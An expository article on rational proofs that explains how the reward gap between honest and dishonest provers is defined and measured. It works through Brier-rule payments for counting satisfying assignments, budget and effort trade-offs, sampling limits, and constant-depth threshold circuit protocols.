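# The reward gap between honest and dishonest provers in rational proofs

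## What a rational proof pays for and what the reward gap measures

A rational proof is a protocol for buying the answer to a computation from a party with more computing power than the buyer. The seller, called the prover, computes an answer and reports it for payment. The buyer, called the verifier, asks the question, flips coins, makes the limited checks its computing power allows, and pays. Both sides know the payment rule in advance. Under a well-designed rule, the prover's expected payment, averaged over the verifier's coin flips, is highest only if the verifier ends up with the correct answer. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) introduced the model with a story in which Merlin tires of proving theorems for free and King Arthur discovers that a paid wizard needs much less questioning than an unpaid one.

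Under such a rule a lie always costs the prover something. The reward gap is how much.

### Proofs without payment and proofs with it

Azar and Micali started from an older model, the interactive proof. There the prover makes a claim about an input, and the verifier asks the prover random questions, then accepts or rejects the claim without paying the prover. The model guarantees completeness, meaning that a true claim, honestly defended, is accepted with high probability, and soundness, meaning that a false claim is accepted only with low probability, whatever the prover does. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) uses the customary thresholds of 2/3 for completeness and 1/3 for soundness. The exact figures hardly matter, because the verifier can make both error probabilities arbitrarily low by repeating the protocol and taking the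 majority result.

In a rational proof, the verifier adopts the prover's answer, right or wrong, and decides only how much to pay. Azar and Micali state explicitly that Arthur, the verifier, does not verify the value he receives, but relies on the ability of Merlin, the prover, to compute it and on Merlin's desire for money. This protection is weaker than the soundness of an interactive proof, which holds even against a prover that would do anything to deceive. A rational proof gives no protection if the prover has an outside reason to lie that is worth more to it than the payment it would lose.

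In exchange, the verifier does less work. A quantity is polynomial in the input length n, measured in bits, if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, for all long enough inputs. The class P contains the yes/no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment (a choice of true and false for its variables that makes the whole formula true) is an NP question, because the assignment serves as the certificate. Counting the satisfying assignments seems to be much harder, and nobody knows a short certificate for the count. Azar and Micali nevertheless obtain the exact count from a single message, using a payment rule originally used to score weather forecasts. Under standard assumptions, no ordinary interactive proof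 can do that with one message from the prover. If the two sides may exchange polynomially many messages, rational proofs and ordinary interactive proofs handle exactly the same yes/no questions.

All of this assumes that the verifier is honest. In *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, Campanelli and Datta remark that the verifier in these protocols is effectively just a "rewarder", and that a dishonest one could bias its coin flips or leave without paying. Azar and Micali assumed that it would do neither. Campanelli and Datta suggest using a smart contract as the rewarder, a program on a blockchain that releases money automatically.

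### A strict inequality, and its size

For a protocol with one message the formal condition fits on a line. Let f be the function that the verifier wants to evaluate, x the input, y the prover's report and R(x, y) the payment, which is random because the verifier flips coins. The budget B is the largest payment the verifier may make, so R lies between 0 and B. Azar and Micali require, for every input x,

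E[R(x, f(x))] > E[R(x, y)] for every y ≠ f(x),

where E is the average over the verifier's coins. The inequality excludes ties and nothing more. A rule under which the truth earns 0.5 on average and the best lie earns 0.4999999999 satisfies it just as well as a rule under which the lie earns zero.

The original model can ignore the size of the reward gap because its prover has unlimited computing power and always chooses the higher average reward. When Azar and Micali extend their result to several rounds, they introduce a symbol Δ for the prover's minimum expected loss from lying, but they require only that Δ is positive and can be written with polynomially many bits. Chen and colleagues count ignoring the gap's size among the main barriers to practical use, since an honest prover may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one, and a real service provider may not care about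 so small a difference.

To measure the difference, set the budget to 1, so that payments lie between 0 and 1. The reward gap is then

Δ(n) = the minimum, over all inputs x of length n, of (expected payment for the best honest strategy on x − expected payment for the best strategy that reports a wrong answer on x).

Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro give essentially this definition in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* and credit it to Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald, who introduced rational arguments in 2014. A rational argument is a rational proof whose guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. Δ is a minimum over inputs as well as lies, so it describes the worst case, and a wrong answer may lose the prover far more than Δ on most inputs.

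The definition concerns a prover that is always wrong, but it also gives a lower bound on the loss of one that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a prover reports a wrong answer with probability ε. In a one-message protocol, it earns the honest average with probability 1 − ε and at least Δ less with probability ε, so its average loss is at least ε × Δ. Campanelli and colleagues state the same bound for an arbitrary prover. With a gap of 0.01, a prover that lies one time in ten loses at least a thousandth of the budget on average, so occasional dishonesty can reduce its reward very little even when the gap looks respectable.

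Chen and colleagues show that one can convert any rational proof into a protocol that pays either 0 or 1 while keeping the expected payments the same. For example, where the original rule pays 0.7, the new one pays 1 with probability 0.7. If a payment of 1 counts as acceptance, Δ is the difference between the probability of accepting a true claim and the probability of accepting a false one about the same input. This is weaker than an interactive proof, which needs a single threshold separating true claims from false ones across all inputs. In a rational proof, a true answer may earn 0.30 and a false one 0.29 on one input, while on another they earn 0.81 and 0.80, so the verifier cannot tell from a high payment whether the answer was right. Chen and colleagues recover completeness and soundness only when the expected payments for all "yes" inputs are noticeably far from those for all "no"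 inputs.

### Noticeable, negligible and neither

"Noticeably" has a technical meaning here. A function of the input length n is noticeable if, for some polynomial p, it is at least 1/p(n) for all large enough n. It is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) for all large enough n. For example, 1/n² is noticeable and 2⁻ⁿ is negligible. At n = 100, they equal 0.0001 and about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

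The word "eventually" matters for inputs of practical size. At n = 50, the negligible function 2⁻ⁿ is almost 90 times as large as 1/n¹⁰, a noticeable function that declines unusually steeply. 2⁻ⁿ stays below 1/n¹⁰ only from n = 59 on. The two labels describe how a gap behaves as inputs grow, not its value at any particular length, so a gap of 1/n²⁰ is noticeable by definition but useless at n = 1000.

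Some gaps are neither negligible nor noticeable, such as one equal to 1/n² when n is even and 2⁻ⁿ when n is odd. It is not negligible, because on even lengths it never drops below 1/n³, and it is not noticeable, because on odd lengths it eventually drops below every inverse polynomial. A noticeable gap is therefore the useful guarantee, since a proof that the gap is non-negligible leaves open that lying barely lowers the prover's expected reward on half of all input lengths.

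Campanelli and colleagues give an example of a noticeable gap, taken from Azar and Micali's later work. The verifier wants to know whether at least k of n input bits equal 1. The prover announces how many do, the verifier looks at one random bit, and the payment depends on the announced number and that bit. Any miscount lowers the expected payment by at least 2/n². The largest payment under this rule is 2, so the gap on the 0-to-1 scale is 1/n².

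### Two conventions that cause confusion

Papers differ on whether to state the gap directly or as its reciprocal. Chen and colleagues say that a protocol has a "γ(n)-utility gap" if every strategy with a wrong answer earns less than the best strategy by more than 1/γ(n). Their γ is thus roughly the reciprocal of Δ, and a smaller γ is a stronger guarantee. They describe a constant utility gap as better than a polynomial one because a lying prover then loses a constant share of the budget instead of a share that shrinks as inputs grow.

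The word "negligible" also has a second meaning. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) call a utility gap negligible, or exponential, if the loss is at least 1/2^(n^k) for some constant k. This is a lower bound on the loss, whereas the cryptographer's "negligible" is an upper bound. Every protocol in their model meets the lower bound automatically. A verifier that runs in polynomial time flips at most polynomially many coins and computes payments with polynomially many digits, so all expected payments are multiples of some exponentially small unit, and two that differ must differ by at least that unit. Since the label guarantees only this minimum loss, a protocol with a "negligible utility gap" may well have a large reward gap too.

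| A wrong answer loses more than | Gap parameter γ | Name used by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 6 | constant |
| 1/n² | n² | polynomial, or noticeable |
| 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | exponential, or "negligible" |

The payment scale can also differ. Payments in the multi-prover paper range from −1 to 1, so its losses must be halved to compare them with gaps on a 0-to-1 scale. Campanelli and Datta divide the loss by the honest payment and require the result to be at least one over a polynomial. If an honest prover earns 0.50 and a dishonest one earns 0.49, their measure gives 2%, while Δ is 0.01.

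### Which deviations have to cost something

A prover can depart from the protocol without leading the verifier to a wrong answer. Suppose the question is whether at least 50 of 100 bits equal 1, the true count is 71, and the prover announces 70. The count is wrong, but the verifier still correctly concludes that the answer is yes.

Whether a harmless departure from the protocol must cost the prover money depends on the definition. In Azar and Micali's definition for several rounds, the honest message must be the unique best choice for a prover that has followed the protocol so far, so even a harmless first departure loses money. Their 2013 follow-up required every departure to lose a non-negligible amount. Chen and colleagues call this condition an ideal utility gap and consider it too strong because, as Guo and his co-authors had pointed out, even the protocols in the 2013 paper do not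 meet it. Guo's group required a noticeable loss only when the prover has a noticeable probability of leading the verifier to a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues' condition applies to strategies that get the final answer wrong, and any protocol that meets it with a polynomial gap also meets Guo's. The reward gap as defined above belongs with these weaker conditions because it compares honest strategies only with strategies that end in a wrong answer.

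In the counting example, the normalised loss is the square of the miscount divided by n². Announcing 70 instead of 71 loses the prover 0.0001. To turn the verifier's answer into a "no", the prover has to announce 49 or fewer, a miscount of at least 22, which loses at least 0.0484. On this input, changing the answer loses several hundred times as much as miscounting by one. But Δ is measured on the worst input, and when there are exactly 50 ones, announcing 49 changes the answer and loses only 0.0001. So the gap for this protocol is the same whether one counts all deviations or only those that change the answer. In a protocol with many rounds the two gaps can differ greatly, since a prover may have many chances to deviate slightly without changing the answer.

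### A one per cent check

The budget arithmetic is easiest to see in a simpler protocol, where the verifier can redo the computation but prefers not to. Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, study this situation for projects such as SETI@home, where a central "boss" gives work to contractors it has no reason to trust, and checking a result often takes as much work as producing it.

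Suppose the verifier recomputes the answer with probability 1%. It pays nothing if this exposes a lie and the full budget otherwise. An honest prover therefore always earns the full budget, while a liar earns it with probability 0.99. On the 0-to-1 scale the expected payments are 1 and 0.99, so the reward gap Δ is 0.01.

The lie puts one cent at risk with a budget of $1 and one dollar at risk with a budget of $100, but Δ is 0.01 in both cases. The money at stake is B × Δ, so raising the budget B increases the stake without improving the protocol. Chen and colleagues therefore hold the budget constant when they compare gaps. Otherwise, a large enough polynomial budget would make a polynomial utility gap look constant. They note that Azar and Micali's 2013 paper instead uses a polynomial-size budget.

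A deposit works the same way. Suppose the prover deposits $99, which it forfeits if the verifier catches it lying, and receives $1 for an uncontested answer. Its outcome can range from −$99 to +$1, a range of $100, and a lie loses 1% of that range, or one dollar. The stake and the reward gap are therefore the same as with a $100 budget and no deposit. The verifier now spends $1 on an honest answer instead of $100, but the prover must be able to afford to leave $99 with a stranger. Campanelli and Datta list the absence of such collateral among the attractions of rational proofs.

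The verifier can also increase the reward gap Δ by doing more work. Checking 10% of the time instead of 1% raises Δ to 0.1, so with a $10 budget, a dishonest prover's expected loss is $1. Always checking raises Δ to 1, but then there is no point in delegating the computation.

### When the prover can save effort

Up to here honesty has cost the prover nothing. Real computations take electricity, machine time or labour, and a prover that sends some default answer saves all of it. Let c be the value of that saving. An honest prover gives up c and earns at least B × Δ more than one whose answer is wrong, so honest work is the better choice whenever

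B × Δ > c.

If the computation costs five cents to run, the 1% check with a $1 budget fails, since a rational prover will not spend five cents to protect one. A budget of anything over $5 repairs this. (The honest payment must also cover the cost of the work, or no rational prover takes the job at all. In the example that is the easier condition.)

The inequality assumes that the default answer is wrong, but a prover who guesses correctly loses nothing. If the guess is right with probability g, the expected loss from guessing is at least (1 − g) × B × Δ, which must exceed c. For a yes/no question answered by coin flip, the required budget doubles, to $10 in the example. It grows further when one answer is much more likely than the other. Belenkiy and colleagues observe that some tasks produce certain outputs more often than others and that a selfish contractor may exploit this. In a search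 where 99% of the answers are "nothing here", a contractor that always reports nothing is wrong one time in a hundred and gets caught in one per cent of those cases. Its expected loss is a ten-thousandth of the budget, so the verifier would have to offer more than $500 per answer to induce it to do five cents' worth of work.

The effort condition also explains, apart from the needs of cryptographic protocols, why theorists distinguish noticeable gaps from negligible ones. If the gap is noticeable and the effort is polynomial, a polynomial budget is enough, though it may be large. With Δ = 1/n² and n = 1000, protecting one cent's worth of effort takes a budget of just over $10,000. With Δ = 2⁻ⁿ, no polynomial budget is enough as inputs grow, and protecting the same cent's worth of effort takes more than 10²⁸ dollars at n = 100.

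## Counting satisfying assignments with an exponentially small gap

The best-known protocol of Azar and Micali solves #SAT, the problem of counting a formula's satisfying assignments. Its reward gap shrinks faster than 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of variables in the formula, not the input length. The prover reports that y of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfy the formula. The verifier tests a single assignment and pays the prover an amount that depends on y and on the result.

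Write q = y/2ⁿ for the reported fraction. The verifier then

1. flips n coins to pick an assignment, and sets b = 1 if it satisfies the formula and b = 0 if not;
2. computes α = q² + (1 − q)²;
3. pays 2q − α + 1 if b = 1, and 2(1 − q) − α + 1 if b = 0.

Multiplying out the squares turns both amounts into 2 − 2(b − q)². They lie between 0 and 2, so halving them gives the rule for a budget of 1:

payment = 1 − (b − q)².

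This is Brier's rule, originally used for weather forecasts, shifted and rescaled so that the prover never has to pay the verifier. Reporting y amounts to forecasting that a random assignment will pass the test with probability y/2ⁿ. A scoring rule sets a forecaster's payment based on the reported probability and the actual outcome. It is strictly proper if only reporting the true probability maximises the expected payment. Brier's rule is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. But the logarithmic rule's penalties can be arbitrarily large, and Azar and Micali needed a rule that fits a fixed budget.

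Take the formula "x₁ or x₂", which three of its four assignments satisfy. The possible reports pay as follows.

| Reported count | Payment if the test passes | Payment if it fails | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.4375 | 0.9375 | 0.5625 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 0.4375 | 0.8125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

A prover maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true count, but one that knows nothing can report that half of all assignments satisfy the formula and always receive a reward of 0.75, whatever the formula.

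### What a wrong count costs

Let p be the true fraction of satisfying assignments. The test passes with probability p, so a report of q earns on average

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report. An honest prover earns 1 − p(1 − p), which lies between 0.75 and 1, and a prover that reports q earns (p − q)² less.

The square is essential because if the verifier paid q after a pass and 1 − q after a fail, the average payment would be linear in q. The prover would then do best by reporting 2ⁿ when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula and 0 when fewer than half do. An expression displayed later in Azar and Micali's proof keeps the squared terms but omits the factor 2 in front of q and 1 − q, which the numbered procedure correctly includes. Without that factor, the best report is q = p/2 + 1/4, so a prover would claim that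 a quarter of all assignments satisfy an unsatisfiable formula.

The smallest possible lie is off by one in the count, which changes q by 2⁻ⁿ and lowers the expected reward by 4⁻ⁿ. The reward gap Δ is therefore 4⁻ⁿ for every formula with n variables, whatever its true count. As a fraction of the budget, the loss is about 10⁻⁶ for n = 10, 10⁻¹² for n = 20 and 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ for n = 100. To put one cent at risk, the verifier would need a budget of about $10,500 for ten variables, $11 billion for twenty and 1.6 × 10⁵⁸ dollars for a hundred.

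The prover loses much more for larger errors. If its report is off by a tenth of all assignments, it loses a hundredth of the budget at any n, which is a decent incentive to get the count roughly right. The verifier hardly needs help with a rough count, though, because it can test 200 random assignments and get within a tenth of the true fraction at least 95% of the time.

With twenty variables and a budget of $1, rounding payments to whole cents would usually give neighbouring counts the same payment, eliminating the gap. Turning the payment into a lottery between 0 and 1, as described earlier, avoids this problem. Musatov and Potapov (2023), in *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs*, implement the lottery exactly by having the verifier pay out the i-th binary digit of the payment with probability 2⁻ⁱ. Reporting a count that is off by one then lowers the chance of winning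 by 4⁻ⁿ. At n = 20, a prover that did this would lose, on average, one win in about a trillion plays.

Azar and Micali extend the protocol from #SAT to all of #P, the class of functions that count certificates which an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The verifier translates the problem into a formula with the same number of satisfying assignments and pays according to that formula. The translation can shrink the gap further. For example, suppose the problem is to count the ways to colour a network of ten nodes with four colours so that no two linked nodes match. The verifier does better to test random colourings directly, because two bits per node describe a colouring, and the resulting 20 bits give a gap of 4⁻²⁰. A common translation instead uses one yes/no variable for each node and colour, so the formula has 40 variables and the gap falls to 4⁻⁴⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵.

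### Brier's rule is the best one-test rule

No other payment based on a single test gives a larger gap for exact counting than the scoring rule does, so the small gap is not due to the choice of scoring rule.

For a fixed report, the average payment is p times the payment after a pass plus 1 − p times the payment after a fail, where p is the true fraction. This is a straight line in p, and its slope lies between −1 and 1 because payments lie between 0 and 1.

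Now compare the lines for two neighbouring counts, y and y + 1. When the true count is y, the line for y has to be higher by at least Δ. When the true count is y + 1, the other line has to be higher by at least Δ. The difference between the lines thus changes by at least 2Δ while p moves by only 2⁻ⁿ, so the line for y + 1 has the greater slope, by at least 2Δ × 2ⁿ. Going from a count of 0 to a count of 2ⁿ takes 2ⁿ such steps, and the slope can rise by at most 2 in total. Therefore

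2ⁿ × 2Δ × 2ⁿ ≤ 2, or Δ ≤ 4⁻ⁿ,

which is exactly what Brier's rule achieves.

### Asking only for the majority

Often the verifier needs less than the exact count, such as whether at least half of all assignments satisfy the formula. Azar and Micali still have the prover report the full count, which the verifier then compares with 2ⁿ/2. If the true fraction is 1/2 + δ or 1/2 − δ, a prover that lies about the answer loses the least reward by reporting a count just across the halfway mark, and that loss is about δ².

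A one-bit protocol gives a much larger gap. In Musatov and Potapov's version, the prover claims "yes" or "no", and the verifier tests one random assignment and pays 1 if the result matches the claim. If the true fraction of satisfying assignments is 1/2 + δ, "yes" earns 1/2 + δ on average and "no" earns 1/2 − δ, so the gap is 2δ. At δ = 0.01, a lie loses 0.02 of the budget, compared with about 0.0001 under the quadratic rule.

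The one-bit rule fails when exactly half of the assignments satisfy the formula, since both claims then earn 1/2. Musatov and Potapov remove such ties by slightly shifting the probability of passing. For instance, the verifier can first flip n extra coins and count the test as passed if all of them land heads, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A formula satisfied by exactly half of the assignments now passes slightly more than half the time, while a formula with one fewer satisfying assignment still passes less than half the time. The worst-case gap is just under 2⁻ⁿ.

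| Variables | Loss from a count off by one | Budget that puts one cent at risk | Smallest loss from a wrong majority bit | Budget that puts one cent at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | $10,500 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | $10 |
| 20 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | $11 billion | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | $10,500 |
| 100 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶¹ | $1.6 × 10⁵⁸ | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | $1.3 × 10²⁸ |

The one-bit protocol roughly doubles the number of variables that a given budget can handle. It is usable for ten variables, though a verifier could also just test all 1,024 assignments. For a hundred variables, it is as impractical as the counting protocol.

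The shorter answer does not by itself explain the improved gap. Whether the count is odd or even is also a yes/no question, yet with one test its gap is at most 4⁻ⁿ, no better than for the full count. The argument about slopes applies unchanged, because it compares only neighbouring counts, which always differ in parity. As the true fraction rises from 0 to 1, the right answer changes once for the majority question but 2ⁿ times for the parity question, and each change uses up some of the available slope.

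Musatov and Potapov also consider one-message protocols in which the verifier uses the problem only as a source of random pass/fail results, and may draw polynomially many of them. They prove that any such protocol for parity needs a report whose length grows at least in proportion to n. With d tests, the average payment for a fixed report is a polynomial of degree at most d in the pass probability p. If reports were short, there would be so few possible reports that, for some pair, the one with the higher average payment would have to switch exponentially many times as p rises. The two polynomials cross at each switch, but two different polynomials of degree at most d can cross at most d times, and d is only polynomial in n.

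### More tests do not rescue the gap

The verifier could try to widen the gap by testing more assignments before it pays. If the payment depends only on the report and k independent tests, how large can the gap for the majority question become?

Take two formulas with the same number of variables, one satisfied by a fraction 1/2 + δ of assignments and the other by a fraction 1/2 − δ. Let D be the total variation distance between the results of k tests on the first and k tests on the second, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the two cases. If a payment between 0 and 1 depends only on the test results, its averages on the two formulas differ by at most D.

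Let Y be the best honest report on the first formula and N the best honest report on the second. Write u₁ for average payments on the first formula and u₂ for those on the second. N leads the verifier to the wrong answer on the first formula, and Y does so on the second, so

u₁(Y) − u₁(N) ≥ Δ and u₂(N) − u₂(Y) ≥ Δ.

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping by report gives

[u₁(Y) − u₂(Y)] + [u₂(N) − u₁(N)] ≥ 2Δ.

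Each bracket compares the same report on the two formulas and is therefore at most D. Hence Δ ≤ D.

It remains to bound D. For one test D is 2δ, so the one-bit protocol already achieves the most that a single test allows. For k tests, a standard inequality says that D ≤ √(1 − A²), where A measures the overlap of the two distributions: for each possible outcome, multiply its two probabilities and take the square root, then add up the results. For one test, A = 2√((1/2 + δ)(1/2 − δ)) = √(1 − 4δ²). Overlaps of independent tests multiply, so for k tests A² = (1 − 4δ²)ᵏ, which is at least 1 − 4δ²k. Therefore

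Δ ≤ D ≤ 2δ√k.

Increasing the number of tests a hundredfold therefore raises the upper bound on the gap only tenfold. With a hundred variables, δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a trillion tests, the gap is still below 2 × 10⁻²⁴. A gap of 1/2 requires at least 1/(16δ²) tests. If a formula has twenty variables and the number of satisfying assignments is one more than half the total, that is about 69 billion tests, although the formula has only about a million assignments.

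A verifier that runs that many tests does not need a prover. Suppose it pays 1 if the claimed bit agrees with the majority of an odd number k of tests. The gap is then the probability that this majority is right minus the probability that it is wrong. At a gap of 1/2, the majority is right 75% of the time, so the verifier could use it and ignore the prover. The same holds for any other payment rule based on k tests, because the best guess from the results is right with an average probability of (1 + D)/2, and D is at least Δ.

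### Reading the formula

The sampling limit applies only to payments that depend on the formula solely through test results. A verifier that also reads the formula can avoid the limit, given enough messages. In a construction from Azar and Micali, the prover answers yes or no, the two sides run an ordinary interactive proof of that answer, and the verifier pays 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects. At the usual thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3, lying lowers the expected payment by at least a third of the budget.

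With a single message, though, reading the formula almost certainly cannot make the gap noticeable. If a one-message protocol for #SAT had a noticeable gap, running its payment rule polynomially many times would estimate the average payment for any report accurately enough to tell the best report from a wrong one. Exact counting would then reduce to searching for a report with a high estimated payment, which is roughly as hard as an NP problem. But by a theorem of Toda, an algorithm with access to exact counts can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of classes built on top of NP. The whole hierarchy would therefore collapse to one of its lowest levels, which few complexity theorists believe happens. So getting an exact count from one message seems to require an exponentially small gap, or at least one that is not noticeable.

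### Perfect maximisers and lazy ones

None of this affects the theorem, which assumes a prover that always picks the report with the highest average payment. Azar and Micali add that the prover need not be greedy, or even a person, because any process that outputs the maximising y is enough. Training a model on Brier-type rewards is a process of this general kind, though it is far from a perfect maximiser.

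Slight bias in the verifier's coin flips can make even a prover that perfectly maximises its expected reward report the wrong count. The prover's best report is the count that, divided by 2ⁿ, is closest to the actual probability that the verifier's randomly chosen assignment satisfies the formula. If the bias shifts that probability by more than half of 2⁻ⁿ, the best report is a wrong count. With a hundred variables, the verifier would have to keep the shift below 4 × 10⁻³¹.

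The small gap is most serious when provers weigh their reward against the computation needed to earn it. The honest prover has to solve a #P problem, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. A lazy prover can instead test random assignments, as the verifier does, and report the fraction that satisfy the formula. After k tests its average loss is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true fraction. This is at most 1/(4k), regardless of the number of variables.

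Suppose one test costs a prover a ten-thousandth of a cent and the budget is $1. With 500 tests, the lazy prover spends 0.05 cents and loses at most another 0.05 cents in expected payment. If the formula has twenty variables and half of its assignments satisfy it, the reported count will typically be wrong by nearly 20,000. Testing all 2²⁰ assignments to get the exact count would cost $1.05, more than the budget. Exhaustive counting becomes cheaper than sampling only once the budget passes about $1.1 million, and each additional variable multiplies that threshold by four.

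The one-bit protocol does somewhat better against this strategy, but not by enough. A prover that tests k assignments and claims whatever the majority suggests loses at most about 0.17/√k of the budget on average, so 10,000 tests keep the loss under 0.2%. A lie loses a lot when δ is large, but then a few tests reveal the truth to both prover and verifier. If δ is tiny, only an exact count settles the question, and a wrong answer loses almost nothing. Chen and colleagues describe provers that respond only to large losses as having bounded rationality. Such a prover has almost no reason to give the right answer on exactly the formulas for which the verifier needs a stronger party's help.

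## Shallow circuits checked in logarithmic time

In the counting protocols, the verifier asks the prover one question. Many computations need more than one, because the verifier must know the answer to one question before it can pay for another. When two payments depend on the same answer, a prover may accept a small loss on one to gain more on the other. The standard remedy keeps the prover honest but shrinks the reward gap with each additional question.

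### Losing a little now to gain more later

Suppose a formula has two groups of ten variables, x and y, and the verifier wants to know how many settings of x are good, meaning that at least half of the 1,024 settings of y then satisfy the formula. To pay the prover for this count by Brier's rule, the verifier picks one x at random and must determine whether it is good. That is itself a majority question, so the verifier also asks the prover how many settings of y satisfy the formula for this x. It tests one random y and pays for this inner count by Brier's rule. It then uses the inner count to determine whether x is good and pays for the outer count accordingly.

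Suppose 512 of the 1,024 settings of x are good. An honest prover earns 0.75 on average for the outer count. A dishonest prover claims that all 1,024 are good and then declares good whichever x the verifier picks, so its outer payment is always 1. It must therefore inflate the inner count for the half of the x's that are not good. If those counts fall one short of the halfway mark, each lie lowers the inner payment by 4⁻¹⁰, or about a millionth. On average, the dishonest prover gains 0.25 on the outer payment and loses less than a millionth on the inner one.

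Azar and Micali first imagine a separate prover for each question, so that nobody can profit from a lie about someone else's question. To replace them with a single prover, they pay for the innermost question in full and multiply each further payment by another factor of Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the gap for a single question. However many questions follow, the further payments add up to less than

Δ/(1 + Δ) + (Δ/(1 + Δ))² + (Δ/(1 + Δ))³ + … = Δ,

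so a lie that loses Δ can never pay for itself later.

With a single prover, the order of the questions also matters. Azar and Micali ask for the outer count last. By then, a single prover knows which x the verifier picked and can forecast the result with certainty, whereas a separate prover would not know x. The verifier therefore has to ask for the outer count before it picks x, as it does in the circuit protocol below.

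The outer count decides the final answer, but the discount makes the reward for it very small. The largest payment for the outer count is now about Δ, and a prover who miscounts by one loses a fraction Δ of that, or about Δ². With k nested questions, the prover loses only about Δᵏ for a miscount by one in the outermost question. In the example, the budget must be $11 billion for an error in the outer count to lose the prover one cent, and a third group of ten variables raises that budget to about $10¹⁶.

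### Circuits made of counting gates

Azar and Micali applied the same method to much smaller computations in their 2013 follow-up. Azar's doctoral thesis, *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs* (2014), gives the full protocol.

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from the bits on its incoming wires. Its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least t of its incoming bits are 1, where t is part of the gate's description. It computes "or" when t = 1 and "and" when t equals the number of incoming wires. The protocol handles circuits of threshold gates whose depth stays constant as the input grows. The verifier does not read the whole circuit, but it must be able to look up the type of any gate and the source of any wire in logarithmic time.

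For a single gate with n incoming bits, the protocol is the bit-counting one from the beginning, with Brier payments and a gap of 1/n². A formula with ten variables is in effect a gate with 1,024 incoming bits, one for each assignment. The circuit case is easier because n counts wires in the circuit itself, so the gap shrinks polynomially rather than exponentially in the size of the problem.

The verifier also has to compute the payment in logarithmic time. The announced count has about log n bits, and squaring it, as Brier's rule requires, takes slightly more than logarithmic time. Azar avoids the squaring by drawing an extra random bit. If the announced fraction of ones is q, Brier's rule subtracts q² + (1 − q)², which is the average probability that the forecast assigns to a bit drawn from the forecast. The verifier instead draws one such bit and subtracts its forecast probability. The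 average payment stays the same, and the verifier only has to add and compare.

For a circuit of depth d, the two sides then proceed as follows.

1. The prover announces how many of the output gate's n incoming bits equal 1.
2. The verifier picks one of those n wires at random, and both sides run the protocol for the circuit of depth d − 1 that feeds it. At the lowest gate, the verifier reads an input bit instead.
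3. The verifier pays what the inner protocol pays, plus a Brier payment for the announced count, with the inner answer as the test result. It scales the Brier payment so that its maximum equals the smallest loss from a lie in the inner protocol.

Let Δ′ be the smallest expected loss from lying about a gate that feeds the output gate. If the prover lies about m of the n such gates, the verifier checks one of those m with probability m/n, so the prover loses at least Δ′ × m/n on average from this check. The prover is also rewarded for reporting how many of the n gates output one. Before scaling, an honest report earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, where p is the fraction of ones, and shifting p by m/n raises this by at most (m/n)(1 − m/n). This reward is scaled by Δ′, so the prover gains at most Δ′ × (m/n)(1 − m/n) from it and still loses at least Δ′ × (m/n)² overall. Lying about a single gate therefore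 loses at least Δ′/n², as does reporting every gate truthfully but miscounting the ones by one. Each layer divides the gap by n², so a circuit of depth d has a gap of about 1/n²ᵈ.

Azar scales the payments so that any lie costs the prover at least $1,000, and finds that the budget then grows in proportion to n²ᵈ. His recursion multiplies the budget by 2n² per layer, although n² would be enough. For constant d, the budget is polynomial in n, and he calls the resulting incentives "very tangible" in the thesis.

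Suppose the input has 1,000 bits and the circuit has two layers of 1,000 gates each below a single output gate. Every gate reads all 1,000 values from the layer beneath it, so evaluating the circuit means processing about two million wires. The verifier receives three ten-bit counts, makes three random picks and reads one input bit. The reward gap and budget for this circuit, and for shallower circuits with gates of the same size, are roughly as follows.

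| Depth | Reward gap | Budget that puts one cent at risk | Budget that puts $1,000 at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | $10,000 | $1 billion |
| 2 | 10⁻¹² | $10 billion | 10¹⁵ dollars |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ dollars | 10²¹ dollars |

The polynomial budget improves on the exponential one as inputs grow, but at depth 3 it is still too large for anyone to pay. The figures also assume that no gate has more wires than the input has bits. A circuit of polynomial size may contain gates with n² or n³ wires, which doubles or triples the exponent.

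No protocol with the same limits can handle more questions than this one. Azar proves that constant-depth threshold circuits can answer every yes/no question that a logarithmic-time verifier can settle in a constant number of rounds with a polynomial budget and messages of logarithmic length. Such short messages allow only polynomially many different conversations. A threshold circuit can go through all of them, average the payments over the verifier's coin flips, and work backwards from the last round to find what a rational prover would say at each step.

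### A penalty for every deviation

Azar's definition requires that a prover who departs from the honest strategy in any way lose more than $1,000 on average. Chen and colleagues call this condition too strong, and the 2013 protocol does not meet it.

One weak point in Azar's proof is that it counts the loss from a lie in the inner protocol in full, although the verifier runs that protocol only for the gate it happens to pick. In the depth-3 example, a prover can miscount by one at a lowest-layer gate, and do so only when the verifier arrives by one particular route. The verifier takes that route once in a million runs, and the miscount then loses a millionth of the inner payment, so the average loss is 10⁻¹² of the budget. With a budget of 10²¹ dollars, that is still a billion dollars, so the budget happens to be large enough to cover this case.

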